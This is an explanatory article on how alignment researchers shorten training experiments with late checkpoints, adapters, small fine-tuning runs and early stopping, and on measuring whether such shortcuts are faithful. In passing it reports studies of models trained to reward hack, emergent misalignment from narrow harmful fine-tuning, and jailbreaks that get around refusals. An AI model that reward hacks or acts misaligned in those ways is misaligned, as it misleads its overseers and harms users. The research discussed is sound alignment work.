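# Shortening alignment experiments with saved checkpoints, low-rank adapters and small fine-tuning runs

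## Why are alignment experiments slow, and which steps can be shortened?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. Alignment research looks for ways to make such models behave safely and as their developers intend, often by experiment. A team picks an alignment intervention (a change to the training data, objective or procedure), trains a model with it, and checks whether the model now, for example, lies less or follows a rule that it used to break.

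Training takes days or months, and few ideas work on the first try, so researchers rely on shortcuts, which are cheaper or faster experiments that stand in for a full run. In a full run, researchers apply the intervention at the point in training where a developer would apply it, then carry out every later stage. Shortcuts vary in fidelity, meaning how closely the effect they measure matches the effect in a full run.

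### Stages, checkpoints and controls

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's final weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of general text. Midtraining continues this training on a much smaller, selected set of documents. The result is a base model, which will continue any text but does not consistently answer questions.

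Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to reproduce example answers. Many developers then train on pairs of better and worse answers, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely.

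The Allen Institute for AI publishes unusually full records of this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the timeline for training a model with 32 billion weights on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs (Nvidia's data-centre chips). Pretraining took about 44 days, midtraining about a day and a half, and a stage for long documents about one more day. Post-training added roughly nine days, including two for SFT and its evaluation and about five for RL. DPO needed only 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Training and evaluating the model took 56 days in total, excluding the research behind the recipe. The team had already shortened that research by using models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

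The share of time each training stage takes depends on the size of the model. For a model of a billion weights, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports several days of pretraining, several days of RL and a few hours of SFT, so the later stages can take as long as pretraining. Every stage takes longer for the largest commercial models. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a competitor who starts later, with better hardware and algorithms, can overtake a run that long.

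Throughout training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Some checkpoints also hold the optimiser's state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to work out its next adjustment to the weights. With that state, a run can resume as though it had never been interrupted.

An experiment needs at least two runs: a treated run with the intervention and a control that is the same run without it. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares four models of 6.9 billion weights that differ in what their training text contains about AI systems but received identical post-training. An intervention that adds documents also adds training, which could itself change behaviour. To account for this, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses a control trained on the same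 number of tokens from unrelated documents.

Alignment experiments are also slow because they usually study the behaviour of the assistant, which doesn't exist until after post-training. Baines and colleagues midtrain the model on documents about a rule or motivation it should absorb. They then have to teach it to follow instructions, and then to do the task on which they test it, though they limited the instruction stage to a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's post-training and left out RL from human feedback.

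### The experiment loop

1. Form an idea precise enough to test, such as "midtraining documents about honest AI systems will make the assistant lie less".
2. Make the data. For an idea like this one, another language model writes the documents. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million of them.
3. Train the treated model and the control.
4. Apply the later stages to both, with the same settings.
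5. Evaluate both. Tice and colleagues pose 4,174 questions, each of which offers an aligned and a misaligned action, in eight differently worded prompts.
6. Decide whether to keep the idea, drop it or change it, and go round again.

The steps from data to decision form a chain. Nobody can train on documents that don't exist yet, or evaluate an assistant before post-training has produced one. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, a system in which AI agents run post-training experiments, write the delay as a sum:

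τ_fb = τ_exec + τ_eval

Here τ_fb is the feedback delay, τ_exec is the time to prepare data and train, and τ_eval is the time to evaluate the result.

Much of the work within a step can often be done in parallel. Synthetic documents don't depend on one another, and neither do most test questions. A team can therefore shorten both data generation and evaluation by sending more requests to a model at once, if its budget and the provider's limits allow. Hughes, an independent alignment researcher, recommends tooling that keeps thousands of requests running at the same time.

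Training is harder to shorten because each weight update starts from the result of the previous one. GPUs can share the work within an update, but the updates must run in order. RL adds another wait because the model must finish generating its answers before an update can use them. In the *Athanor* runs, each batch had to wait for its longest answer, which left GPUs below 10% utilisation for 155 GPU-hours.

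Whole runs can also be done in parallel. The control needs no new documents, so it can start before the treated run. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for SFT at once, with 256 GPUs for each, and had all four results after 36 hours.

The best records of how much research time goes to waiting come from AI agents that do machine-learning research on their own. Zhou and colleagues gave four agents 104 hours to post-train a 4-billion-parameter model. The median agent turn lasted four seconds, the median RL job 1.6 hours and the median full evaluation 26 minutes, and the agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), waiting for training plus submitting and grading evaluations took 35–95% of elapsed time, depending on the run. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), running experiments took 67–83%. These agents worked mostly on capabilities,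 and people think much more slowly than agents, so the share for a human alignment team is probably lower, though thinking faster would not shorten the wait.

### Compute and calendar time

Compute is the work chips do, usually counted in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU busy for one hour. Calendar time is how long the result takes to arrive. If training divided perfectly among chips, calendar time would equal GPU-hours divided by the number of GPUs. Each run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100-hours, which would then take about 104 days on eight GPUs or a little over three days on 256.

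Reducing an experiment's compute does not necessarily shorten the wait for its results. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) estimates how long university hardware would need to reproduce Pythia-1B, a small language model originally trained on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. More efficient software reduced the estimate to 72 GPU-days, which would take 18 days on four A100 GPUs. That is less than half the original compute but six times the wait, because the training would run on far fewer GPUs. Eight A100s would take an estimated nine days and one would take 72, with the same total compute.

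Extra GPUs stop helping eventually. The usual way to use more of them is to enlarge the batch, the amount of text that the model processes between one update and the next. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a point they also waste data. *Power Lines*, a study of how pretraining scales, puts numbers on this. If D_min is the least data that could reach a given loss (the model's prediction error), then a run with batch size B needs

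D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

where B_crit is the critical batch size. *Power Lines* (2025) takes training time as proportional to D / B, so the time varies as D_min × (1/B + 1/B_crit). Suppose a team already trains at the critical size and doubles both its batch and its GPUs. The data, and with it the compute, goes up by half, and the time falls by only a quarter. No batch size gets below D_min / B_crit. *LIBRA* (2026) describes the critical size as a transition rather than a hard limit, and notes that the useful batch size generally grows as training proceeds.

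Running many experiments at once raises throughput but doesn't shorten any single experiment. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) compares a single AI agent with a team of ten on trials that each had a ten-minute budget. The single agent finished 2.26 trials an hour and the team finished 18.15. That is a large gain for a researcher with ten independent ideas, but it helps very little when each idea depends on the last result, because one trial has to finish before the next can start.

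Waiting for GPUs can also slow experiments. One respondent to a 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues reported waits of up to two or three days for a university's GPUs, a delay that GPU-hours don't include.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical experiment on synthetic midtraining documents, making the data takes 6 hours, training takes 72, post-training takes 24 and evaluation takes 6. The control runs at the same time on its own GPUs.

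| Version | Data | Training | Post-training | Evaluation | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 6 h | 72 h | 24 h | 6 h | 108 h | – |
| Training cut to 1 h | 6 h | 1 h | 24 h | 6 h | 37 h | 2.9× |
| Post-training omitted as well | 6 h | 1 h | – | 6 h | 13 h | 8.3× |
| Data and evaluation cut to 2 h each as well | 2 h | 1 h | – | 2 h | 5 h | 21.6× |

Making the training step 72 times faster makes the whole experiment less than three times as fast, because post-training still takes 24 hours. Removing post-training cuts the total to 13 hours, roughly an 8-fold speedup over the full run. Data and evaluation now take 12 of those 13 hours, so even instantaneous training would save only one more. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall speedup.) The data and evaluation steps are now worth shortening. Cutting each to 2 hours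 would have reduced the full run only from 108 hours to 100, but it reduces the short version from 13 to 5.

Cutting the time from 108 hours to 13 also means a person can get results overnight instead of waiting four and a half days. Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, describes good turnaround in his *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* as discussing an idea one day and reporting the next day whether it worked.

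If the team has only one set of GPUs, the treated run and control must run one after the other, and the totals rise to 210 and 20 hours. If instead both versions of the experiment wait 48 hours in a queue, the totals are 156 and 61 hours, and the speedup falls from 8-fold to about 2.6-fold.

### Four shortcuts

Starting from a late checkpoint shortens training by skipping most of it. The researcher loads a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining, or the finished base model, and applies the intervention only from there. Training a finished base model further on document text is called continued pretraining. The midtraining run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, started from the public checkpoint at the end of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Allen Institute model. It also loaded the optimiser's state, and it did not have to repeat the first 1,907,359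 updates.

An adapter reduces the compute needed for the training step and sometimes makes it faster. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas with a LoRA adapter the researcher freezes the original weights and trains only a small low-rank matrix product that is added to them. The optimiser then tracks far fewer numbers, so the run can fit on fewer GPUs, but whether it also finishes sooner depends on the set-up. For example, a 72-hour run that moves from 64 GPUs to eight may use seven-eighths less compute and still take 72 hours.

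A small fine-tuning run on a fixed model shortens the training step and usually eliminates the post-training step. The researcher briefly fine-tunes one finished model, often a small one that already follows instructions, on a modest set of examples. Because each new idea is tested on the same model, the researcher can reuse the code, the tests and often the control.

Early stopping shortens the training step. The researcher tracks a predictive metric, an early or low-compute measurement used to forecast the final result, and ends the run once the forecast looks settled. If the forecast is bad enough, the team can also skip post-training and the full evaluation for that idea.

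All four methods mainly shorten training, so their savings overlap. Stopping the one-hour training run in the example halfway through would reduce the total time from 13 hours to 12.5.

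## What must a shortcut reproduce to be faithful?

The effect of an alignment intervention is the treated model's score minus the control's. A full run has one effect and a shortcut has another:

E_full = T_full − C_full

E_short = T_short − C_short

T and C are the two models' scores on a test. To be faithful, a shortcut has to reproduce the full run's effect, but not its raw scores. If misalignment falls from 40% to 30% in a full run and from 70% to 60% in a shortcut, the effect is −10 percentage points in both, even though the shortcut's models behave much worse.

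The comparison only works if both effects are measured with the same test. Many alignment scores are the share of a model's answers that another language model, the judge, marks as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that this share depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions. For example, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as misaligned only if the judge scores it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

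### Five kinds of agreement

E_short can match E_full in some ways and not in others, and different research decisions need different kinds of match.

A shortcut usually needs to get at least the sign of an effect right, meaning that an intervention that helps in the shortcut also helps in the full run. Otherwise, a team may adopt something harmful or drop something useful. Tice and colleagues found a case where a shortcut that stopped at the base model would have given the wrong sign. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems to the training text raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%. After post-training, however, the model trained with those documents was less misaligned than the one trained without them, possibly because post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the model has already seen plenty of it.

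A team with ten candidate datasets and the budget for one full run needs the shortcut to rank the datasets correctly. The shortcut can double every effect as long as the best dataset still ranks first.

A shortcut needs to reproduce the size of an effect when developers must weigh a benefit against a drawback. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered average capability scores by 2 to 4 points. A developer might accept that for a 25-point fall in misalignment but not for a 3-point fall. Shortcuts can easily get the size wrong while getting the sign right. Turner and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model produced misaligned answers up to 36% of the time. A single LoRA adapter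 of the lowest possible rank produced them 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Both methods show that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, but the adapter would be a poor guide to how much full fine-tuning causes. A more typical adapter might come closer, because the researchers had deliberately looked for a minimal change that would still cause the behaviour.

Persistence means the effect is still there after later training. Anyone who wants to change pretraining or midtraining needs to know whether the effect persists, because users only interact with the model after post-training. A shortcut that skips post-training can't measure persistence, so the team has to assume it or test it separately.

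The most demanding kind of agreement requires the same internal change to produce the behaviour in both models. Researchers need this if they plan to use the shortcut's model to learn how the behaviour works or to build a detector for it. It also matters for predicting what a model will do in untested situations, since two models can get the same score for different reasons.

Baines and colleagues trained such a pair. They midtrained a model on documents about a fictional charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly among trading crews. They then fine-tuned one copy on example decisions in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. For another copy, they replaced 2% of the examples with decisions that put profit first. In conversation, the two models answered questions about the charter equally well and endorsed it at about the same rate. When they had to assign crews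 and the charter conflicted with profit, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second 13%. A shortcut that compared the models only in conversation would have missed this difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a team tests four interventions with both a shortcut and a full run. The invented numbers below give the change in misalignment in percentage points, so a negative number means misalignment fell.

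| Intervention | Full run | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −30 |
| B | −12 | −10 |
| C | −5 | −12 |
| D | +2 | 0 |

A common measure of ranking is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the shortcut puts in the same order as the full run. The same measure can compare rankings from small and large models. Four interventions make six pairs, and the shortcut orders all of them correctly except B and C, for an accuracy of 83%. Guessing would get about half right.

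Whether 83% is good enough depends on what the team wants to do. If it can do only one full run, it will pick A, which is correct. If it can do two, it will pick A and C and miss B, which is more than twice as effective as C. If it needs to know how much each intervention helps, the shortcut is too inaccurate, since it overstates A's effect by half and makes C look 2.4 times as strong as it is. If the team is checking for harm, it will probably approve D, because an effect of zero looks safe.

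Pairwise accuracy also weights every pair equally. If the shortcut had swapped A and B instead of B and C, its accuracy would still be 83%, but the team with one full run would have used it on the wrong intervention.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is an intervention that works in the shortcut but not in the full run. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar outputs to related prompts or across repeated attempts. The models had been deliberately trained to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded. Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking in models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but at 70 billion parameters it increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. A team that tested only the smaller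 models could easily have reported a false positive. The reversal is tentative, because the ten runs covered two models and five methods with one seed each.

A false positive can also come from a flaw in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in the examples' answer lengths. With the lengths evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

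A shortcut produces a false negative when an intervention fails in it but would have worked in a full run. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a way to influence which behaviours a model generalises from its later training. The method reduced misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model, had mixed results at 550 billion and did not work consistently at 30 billion. A team that tried it only on the smallest model would probably have abandoned it. However, the researchers had tuned their settings on the 120-billion model, so the inconsistent results at 30 billion may be due more to those settings than to the model's size.

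In a clearer case, Baines and colleagues found that 50 million tokens of midtraining on their charter documents raised a 12-billion-parameter model's charter-following to 65%, compared with 22% in the control. In a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate was 12% with midtraining and 9% in the control, and no amount of midtraining they tried made a real difference.

The researchers found both of these false negatives only because they also trained larger models. Normally a team gives full runs only to the ideas that pass the shortcut, so it discovers its false positives but not its false negatives. Suppose it screens 50 ideas, of which 10 would work in a full run. The shortcut passes 6 of those 10, along with 8 of the 40 that wouldn't work. After 14 full runs, the team knows about all 8 false positives, but it can't tell from its records which of the 36 rejected ideas are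 the 4 that would have worked.

The only direct way to estimate the false-negative rate is to give a random sample of rejected ideas a full run. In this example, nine runs would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the four lost ideas. That is a lot of computing for ideas the team expects to fail, so it makes sense to do this at a small scale, where full runs are practical.

### Seed noise

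Two training runs with the same data and settings don't produce the same model, because the software chooses random starting values for any new weights and shuffles the training examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Seed noise is the variation in results between runs that differ only in their seed.

Let s be the standard deviation of the score across such runs. The average of n runs then has a variance of s²/n. An effect is the difference between two averages, one for the treated runs and one for the controls, so if the runs are independent and equally noisy their variances add up to 2s²/n. The standard error of the effect is the square root of that:

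SE = s√(2/n)

If s is 4 points, one run per arm gives a standard error of 5.7 points. Eight runs per arm reduce it to 2 points, and 32 reduce it to 1 point. With one run per arm and normally distributed noise, an intervention that really lowers misalignment by 5 points has about a 19% chance of appearing to raise it. With eight runs per arm, the chance is under 1%. Testing many interventions adds to the problem, because the one with the best result probably also benefited from chance.

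Noise alone could explain the mistake about B and C in the worked example. Even if the shortcut were perfectly faithful, so that B was truly 7 points better than C there too, a single run of each would put them in the wrong order about 11% of the time.

Teams often compare several interventions with the same control, so any error in the control shifts every estimated effect by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the ranking of the interventions, but it can flip the sign of every effect at once. If the control comes out 5 points less misaligned than usual, every intervention looks 5 points worse than it is. Extra runs are therefore more useful for the control than for any single intervention.

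Published results suggest that an s of 4 points is plausible. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, repeating each run with five seeds, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a 9-point range suggests an s of around 4. That is probably high for these experiments, because it comes from the worst case and includes some randomness in how the models generated their answers. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the seed changed only the size of the effect.

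Africa and Mani found much more variation. One consistency method lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, and reward hacking rose in about a fifth of runs. The runs differed in base model as well as seed, so this spread isn't a measurement of s. Because the averages were unstable, Africa and Mani mainly reported the percentage of runs in which misalignment fell.

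Averaging over seeds seems to help. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured human-like cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three seeds. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one. But the average over seeds correlated strongly with the scores of the fully fine-tuned model that the experiment was meant to reproduce.

Some of what looks like seed noise is measurement noise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared runs with different learning schedules and found that the largest gap between their scores shrank as the number of test answers grew. If a model gives misaligned answers 40% of the time, a test with 100 independent answers has a standard error of 4.9 points, even if training adds no variation. With 2,400 answers, the standard error drops to 1 point. Collecting more answers usually takes much less compute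 than training more models, so it makes sense to do that first.

However, sampling more answers from one model doesn't show how much the results would vary if the model were retrained. *SHARD* (2026), which tests a method for making models both safe and helpful, says that retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much. The researchers instead generated five sets of answers from the same trained adapters, and they acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning rather than alignment, the variance from training was roughly twice the variance from sampling.

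### Uncertainty in the full run

Results from full runs also vary with the random seed, and researchers often do only one run. Tice and colleagues could not afford several seeds, so their error bars show variation across prompt wordings, not across training runs. Baines and colleagues also used one seed for most of their results. Tice and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but newer evidence suggests it is less stable. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 models and measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, worked on each one. About half the variance between models came from the pretraining data, a third from the particular pretraining run and a fifth from the post-training seed, though these estimates are rough.

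If a shortcut starts every run from one checkpoint, repeating the experiment with new post-training seeds will miss the variation between checkpoints, which is larger than the variation those seeds produce. Sharing a checkpoint makes it easier to compare a treated model with its control, because both inherit the same quirks, but the result may only hold for that checkpoint.

Checking a shortcut against a full run combines the noise from both:

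SE of (E_short − E_full) = √(2s_short²/n_short + 2s_full²/n_full)

If s is 4 points for both the shortcut and the full experiment, and each has one run per arm, the standard error is 8 points. The shortcut's 10-point overstatement of A in the worked example would then be weak evidence that the shortcut is unfaithful. Eight shortcut runs per arm would reduce the standard error only to 6 points, because the single pair of full runs contributes 5.7 by itself. A team that wants to know how faithful its shortcut is will have to repeat some full runs.

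### Is the full run the right standard?

Even a perfectly measured full run may be a poor copy of how AI companies train their models. Tice and colleagues used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones and stopped post-training after SFT and DPO, leaving out reasoning-focused training and RL on tasks with checkable answers, both now common at leading companies. Their tests were about deception and power-seeking, but their post-training safety data was mostly about misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests. Baines and colleagues based their methods on public information and expect that companies have more effective ones.

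Errors can therefore enter at two steps, from the shortcut to the full research run and from that run to production training. If each step preserves the order of 90% of pairs and the mistakes are independent, the shortcut agrees with production on 82% of pairs. Both steps preserve the order of 81% of pairs, and both reverse the order of another 1%, which restores it.

A shortcut can also be more realistic than the full run in some respects. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could reason reliably for their RL experiments, so they took the weight changes from midtraining a base model and added them to the public instruction-tuned version of the same model, a technique called grafting. The instruction-tuned version had already gone through its developer's post-training, which the team's usual pipeline imitates only in a much reduced form. If a grafted model and a full research run give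 different results, it isn't obvious which is the better guide to a commercial model.

What a shortcut must reproduce depends on the claim. A full research run is enough to show that an intervention can work under a particular training recipe. Predicting its effect on a commercial model requires a comparison with that model's training, which outsiders usually can't make because they don't have the data or the recipe.

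## Can an intervention start from a late checkpoint instead of from scratch?

Researchers can often start from a late checkpoint to test whether adding text helps, but they can't use one to test removing text from pretraining, because the model has already been trained on that text.

### How branching works

Branching means starting one or more new runs from the same saved checkpoint. The researcher loads the weights and, if the developer saved it, the optimiser's state. Most developers use the Adam optimiser or a close relative, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the gradient (how the model's error changes as weight w changes), then each update works roughly like this:

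m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change. If the release contains only the weights, both averages start again from zero, and the first few updates depend on very little data. The slower average takes roughly 1/(1 − β₂) updates to recover, which is 20 updates if β₂ is 0.95 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. That hardly matters in a long run, but a short branch may have only a few hundred updates.

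The researcher then has to choose a learning rate. Developers usually lower it during training, often along a cosine curve:

η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

where t is the number of updates so far and T is the total. Tice and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.0003 to 0.000012 over pretraining. By this formula, it had fallen to about 6% of its peak when pretraining was 90% complete. A branch that continued at such a low rate might show no effect from the new documents simply because the weights barely moved.

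One solution is re-warming, which means raising the learning rate over the first few updates and then lowering it again. For their late-start runs, Tice and colleagues re-warmed to three-quarters of the original peak and then decayed the rate to zero. But large updates can overwrite earlier learning, so a re-warmed branch will differ from its checkpoint even if its training data includes no new documents.

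A developer who plans to branch can use a constant-then-decay schedule to avoid re-warming the learning rate. The rate stays level for most of pretraining and falls only at the end. Researchers can branch from any checkpoint saved while the rate is level and give each branch its own decay, so every branch follows the same schedule as an uninterrupted run of the same total length.

Next, the researcher mixes the new documents with replay data so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. More replay protects those abilities better, but it makes the branch longer or leaves less room for the new text.

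The control is a branch from the same checkpoint with the same learning rates, replay data and number of tokens, but with unrelated documents in place of the new ones. Comparing against the untouched checkpoint isn't enough, because re-warming the learning rate can change a model's behaviour by itself.

### Synthetic documents added throughout or late

Tice and colleagues directly compared late starts with a full run. All their models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. In the full run, about 1% of the text in both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens in total, consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and take the aligned action.

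The midtraining variant started from an ordinary checkpoint at the end of pretraining and trained on 500 million tokens of these documents, spread through midtraining. The continued-pretraining variant started from the finished base model and trained on a billion more tokens, half from synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. The team also made all three variants with documents in which the AI system takes the misaligned action. Every model then went through the same SFT and DPO.

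The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The post-trained models had no system prompt (standing instructions about how to behave).

| Where the documents went | Synthetic tokens | Aligned documents, base model | Aligned documents, post-trained | Misaligned documents, base model | Misaligned documents, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (baseline) | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
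| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 73.5 | 45.7 |

With aligned documents, the late starts also lowered misalignment. After post-training, adding documents throughout lowered it by 21.7 percentage points, and continued pretraining lowered it by 19.7 with less than a tenth of the synthetic data. Midtraining alone lowered it by 10.7 points, about half the full effect. With a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, midtraining alone achieved about 80% of the full effect.

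The 2-point gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to show that the full run is better. Variation from prompt wording alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.7 points, and each kind of training was run only once. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison after filtering most discussion of AI out of the corpus, continued pretraining did better, at 11.9% against 15.6% for the full run.

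The methods ranked differently before post-training. The later the documents were added, the more they changed the base model's answers, so continued pretraining looked much stronger than adding documents throughout. Post-training removed this advantage, so a team that tested only base models would probably have overestimated what a late start can do.

Late starts are less reliable for testing misaligned documents, where they reversed the sign of the effect. After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining was 8 points less misaligned than the baseline, while the two late-start models were 10 and 11 points more misaligned. Real web text about misbehaving AI systems appears throughout pretraining, so adding it only late in training may be a poor way to study its effects.

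However, in the full run with misaligned documents, the misalignment rate dropped sharply in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents hadn't changed. The team found no obvious fault in the set-up that would explain the drop. Running more seeds would show whether the reversal is typical or specific to this run.

Late starts may also understate side effects. Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered average capability scores by 4 points, while both late starts lowered them by 2. Each condition was run with one seed, so this is only weak evidence of a real difference.

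The baseline for the two continued-pretraining runs did not receive the extra billion tokens, so it isn't a token-matched control. Comparing the two runs with each other partly makes up for this. They had the same amount of training and replay but opposite documents, and ended 30.5 points apart after post-training. Extra training alone can't explain that gap, although it could have shifted both models relative to the baseline.

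The table's percentages come from 2,671 two-choice test questions, and the team wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each question. The post-trained models showed the same pattern on 1,503 other questions that had no matching documents: 29.2% for the baseline, 9.6% for aligned documents throughout, 21.6% for midtraining and 12.6% for continued pretraining. The models had therefore learned more than the answers to particular questions. But choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task where no options are given.

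A late start is most useful for comparing candidate datasets. Tice and colleagues used midtraining to compare their documents with two sets of stories: classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, and tales about a virtuous character whose name was a special token. Their documents reduced misalignment much more than either set of stories. They tried the stories only in midtraining, so nobody knows whether full runs would rank the three datasets in the same order.

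### What a late start saves

A full run took about 20,000 H100-hours for 550 billion tokens plus post-training, or roughly 36 H100-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, midtraining takes about 1,800 H100-hours and the billion tokens of continued pretraining take 36. On 64 GPUs, the full run would take about 13 days, midtraining 28 hours, and the continued pretraining 34 minutes. These estimates assume that every token takes the same amount of compute, but the later stages used longer documents, which usually take more compute per token.

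Tice and colleagues describe continued pretraining as the final 1% of base-model training. But this variant uses only 1 billion of 551 billion tokens, or 0.18%, so it needs less than a fifth of the compute that 1% would.

At this scale, post-training takes most of the time. SFT used about 4 billion tokens, four times as many as the continued pretraining, and would take around 145 H100-hours by the same estimate, or a little over two hours on the 64 H100s that the team used for SFT. DPO then took five hours on six B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Going from the finished base model to a post-trained treated model would therefore take about eight hours, including about half an hour for the intervention.

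Branching saves even more when a team tests several ideas. Testing ten datasets against one shared control this way would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, including post-training and counting the two kinds of GPU equally. Eleven full runs would take 220,000. Unless the team can use a public base model, it also has to train the shared one once, which takes nearly 20,000 GPU-hours.

Skipping post-training would save most of the remaining eight hours, but it would also hide cases where the effect doesn't last. For example, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from training on documents about compassion disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

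### Starting partway through pretraining

A branch can also start much earlier than midtraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety interventions began. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and in some runs inserted a special tag into harmful text. The interventions started after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, and until then the models saw only safety-filtered text. A fourth model saw only this filtered text throughout, without the interventions.

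The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. Under ordinary sampling, which picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the base and instruction-tuned models generally complied least with harmful requests when the intervention started at 20% or 60%. After further fine-tuning on maths problems, the 20% start did best.

Sam and colleagues also tested SafeBeam, a method of generating text that develops ten possible continuations at once and discards the half most likely to produce the harm tag next. SafeBeam generally worked best in models that had started the intervention at 0%, perhaps because they had the whole run to learn what the tag meant. But it worked best in models that had started at 20% or 60% when the researchers attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply.

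These results make it hard to argue that safety data must be present from the first token. But they don't isolate the effect of timing, because a model that starts seeing safety data earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues argue that something other than quantity must matter, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data. Their results rule out the idea that more is always better, but not the possibility that a middle amount is best, with too many refusals or rewritten pages doing harm.

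In these runs, a later start also meant a longer period of training on only safe text. An ordinary public checkpoint has usually been trained on many harmful web pages in their original form, but none of the four models had been. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the same interventions would work when added to an ordinary public checkpoint.

Even the 60% start left 240 billion tokens of training, compared with 50 billion and 1 billion in the late runs of Tice and colleagues. A team that branched there would still have to do 40% of pretraining for each idea it tested. Sam and colleagues appear to have trained one model for each starting point and type of intervention. Their error bars for harmful answers show only the variation between samples from the same model, so small differences between starting points may be noise.

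The experiment by Tice and colleagues also changed more than the timing. Adding documents throughout training used 11 times as many as adding them late. The two late variants used equal amounts, but the documents made up about 1% of the text over roughly 12,000 updates in one, and about 50% over roughly 240 updates in the other. Any of these differences could explain why midtraining had the weaker effect after post-training.

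To isolate timing, a team could insert the same 500 million tokens, at the same density and learning rate, after 20%, 60% and 95% of pretraining. Each model would finish the run on ordinary text and have its own control. To measure the effect of quantity, the team would vary the number of documents at one fixed point. A team that only wants a shortcut doesn't need to separate all these causes, as long as the late start and the full run give the same answer. But it does need to know their separate effects if it will use the result to decide when a developer should add the documents.

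### Why removing text is different

A developer may want to delete text from the training data instead of adding to it. Suppose a topic is spread evenly through 550 billion training tokens. Filtering it out of midtraining removes only 9% of the model's exposure to it, and the model has already learned from the other 91%. Even if a branch like this shows no effect, the same filter might have worked well when applied from the start of training.

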